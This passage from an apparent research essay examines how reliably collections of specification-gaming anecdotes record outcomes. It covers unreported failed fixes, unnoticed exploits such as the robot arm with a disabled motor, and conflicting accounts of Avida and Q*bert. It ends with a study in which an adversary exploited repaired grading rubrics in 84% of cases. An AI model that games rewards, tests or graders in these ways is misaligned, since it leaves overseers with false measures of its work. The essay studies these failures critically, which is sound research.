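The roughly 58 submissions that Lehman and colleagues left out add more uncertainty. If each described one case with a fix, the share of cases with a successive exploit could range from 3 of 67 (about 4%), if all of those fixes worked at the first attempt, to 61 of 67 (91%), if they all led to another exploit. Neither extreme is plausible, and many of the 58 may not have involved a fix. These submissions are also only a small part of what is missing, because they include only stories that someone thought were worth sending.

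### Failures that leave no record

Selection for surprise makes fixes look less effective than they are. Other gaps in the record have the opposite effect, and the most important one arises when researchers keep trying until a fix works. Suppose each fix has a 25% chance of producing the intended behaviour, regardless of earlier attempts. A researcher who never gives up will eventually succeed, needing four fixes on average. The table above would list the last reported outcome as "intended behaviour", just as it would for a project in which the first fix worked.

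The number of exploits can distinguish those two projects only if researchers report their failed fixes, and they have little reason to. According to Lehman and colleagues, papers by convention present the final successful experiments "as if they were all that were performed", and reviewers often punish anyone who departs from this. Ellefsen and colleagues' paper, for example, includes the random order of food and poison but not the exploit that led to it, so someone who knew only the paper would count no exploits and no fixes.

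Most researchers do give up at some point. With the same 25% chance, someone who stops after three failed fixes will succeed in 58% of projects:

1 − 0.75³ ≈ 0.58

The other 42% will rarely lead to a paper. If only successful projects were published, a survey of the literature would find that every project had succeeded. The carbon search is the only abandoned project in the table, and it is there because Punch described it for a collection of anecdotes. Lehman and colleagues think other stories have probably already been lost as researchers retire.

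Some recorded successes may also be exploits that nobody noticed. Suppose that 60 of 100 fixes work, 40 lead to another exploit, and researchers notice 30 of those 40. They will record 70 successes, of which 10 are false.

Whether anyone notices an exploit depends on whether something prompts them to look. David Moriarty and Risto Miikkulainen were evolving neural networks to move a simulated robot arm to a target in the air. After a change to the simulator, evolution took five times as long as before, so they watched the arm. A bug had disabled its main motor. The arm was turning its elbow slowly away from the target and whipping it back, which swung the whole robot round a little at a time until it reached the target. Because the arm still did what the score required, without the delay they might have published the result without knowing that the motor was off.

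Researchers can also suspect an exploit where there is none. Babak Hodjat's system evolved a set of rules for forwarding a chosen signal that seemed too small to do the job. His team suspected an exploit and tested the rules on every possible case. The rules were right every time, because they used the order in which the program evaluated them. Few tasks are small enough for such a complete check. Researchers also tend to run checks when a result looks odd and stop once it looks right. Lehman and colleagues recommend that people regularly watch their simulated solutions, which would catch a falling tower but probably not a small gain from an error in the simulated physics.

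### Memory, retelling and copying

Even published accounts of the same case can differ. Avida is the clearest successive exploit in the record, and three accounts of it end differently. Zimmer's 2005 article describes one exploit and no successful fix. The 2018 collection describes two exploits and then a fix that worked. The entry in *Specification Gaming Examples*, which credits the 2018 collection, includes both exploits but omits the final fix. A tally of successful fixes would therefore include Avida only if it relied on the 2018 collection.

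The accounts also differ on Ofria's aim. According to Zimmer, he wanted to see what would happen if he stopped the organisms from adapting, so their escape from the test answered his question. According to the 2018 account, he needed constant replication rates to study robustness to mutation, and the escape ruined the experiment. He may have had both aims, but whether the escape counts as a failure depends on which one it is judged against.

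First-hand accounts of an exploit can disagree about its cause. Chrabaszcz and colleagues explained one of their Q*bert exploits by the points for killing the enemy, which were enough to earn an extra life. Lehman and colleagues, with Chrabaszcz as a co-author, attributed it to a known bug that kept the game from counting the player's jump as a lost life. The two explanations suggest different fixes. A researcher could repair a bug in the game's code, but if the game works as designed, the flaw is in using its points as the score.

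Short summaries lose or change other details. Randløv and Alstrøm's bicycle circled its starting point, but in *Specification Gaming Examples* it circles the goal. Its entry on Road Runner describes the agent killing itself on the first level to avoid losing on the second, but in Saunders and colleagues' account, the agent gained points by repeating the first level. The entry also omits the Blocker and how the agent got around it, so one of the few experiments on this question looks like an ordinary anecdote. The entry on Eurisko describes it winning two years in a row but omits the new rules in the second year.

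A few entries may not describe exploits. In one, an agent made a key reappear in the game Montezuma's Revenge, supposedly through a flaw in the emulator, the program that imitates the original console. But according to the entry, which links to a discussion of the point, this may be an intentional feature of the game.

The two collections also classify differently a circuit that Adrian Thompson evolved to distinguish two frequencies. The circuit did the task perfectly, but only at the temperature of the laboratory, and it got worse when he disabled parts that were not connected to the main circuit. Krakovna's list includes it as specification gaming, while Lehman and colleagues put it among legitimate solutions that exceeded expectations. By the definition used here, the circuit was a success if Thompson wanted it only for his laboratory, but not if he wanted it for general use.

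In another entry, computer-controlled ships in the video game Elite Dangerous attacked players with impossibly powerful weapons. The entry quotes an explanation that a networking problem had let the ships merge the properties of different weapons. It mentions no score or search, so this looks like an ordinary software fault.

Many entries cite research papers, but others cite videos, a magazine or a comment on a website. One comment describes an evolved image classifier that used load times to tell where each image was stored on a hard drive, and labelled the image by its location. The story is plausible, but the entry gives no paper or code to check it against.

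The two collections are not independent. Fourteen of the list's 62 entries credit or cite Lehman and colleagues. Three more, Thompson's circuit and the two Q*bert exploits, also appear in the 2018 collection, although the list credits other people for them, so at least 17 entries overlap. Another ten entries credit a list by the writer Gwern Branwen. Both collections repeat a single account by Ofria of Avida's second exploit, so any mistake in it would appear in both.

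### Counting the fixes that nobody would tell a story about

Lehman and colleagues suggest surveying researchers to find out how often evolution surprises them. They note that a survey would still depend on self-reports, and that going further might mean measuring researchers' physiological signals while they work. A survey would help show how common exploits are, but it would miss fixes that worked at once, because those wouldn't surprise the researchers.

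It would be better here to ask researchers about the last fix they made, whatever the result. Booth and colleagues similarly asked practitioners how they had designed their most recent reward. Asking about the latest case stops people from choosing their most memorable one. They would still be vague about details and might not have noticed a new exploit, so it would be even better to record each fix when it is made and have someone else watch the behaviour afterwards.

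*Recursive Reward Improvement via Adversarial Meta-Prompt Evolution* reports repeated attacks on grading rubrics, including the attacks that failed. The adversary found a new exploit in 247 of 293 cases (84%) and failed in the other 46. The collections of anecdotes have no comparable record of failures, so they can't give a success rate. The 84% measures how often an adversary that was told to look for exploits and could read the rubric still got round it after one repair. The study also counts an attack as successful unless the honest answer beats it by at least 0.20 points, so an exploit can succeed even if it scores lower than the honest answer. In a separate set of repairs made before training, the honest answer scored higher on 33% of tasks, but by the required margin on only 22%. Nobody has made a comparable count for simulators or hand-written rewards.
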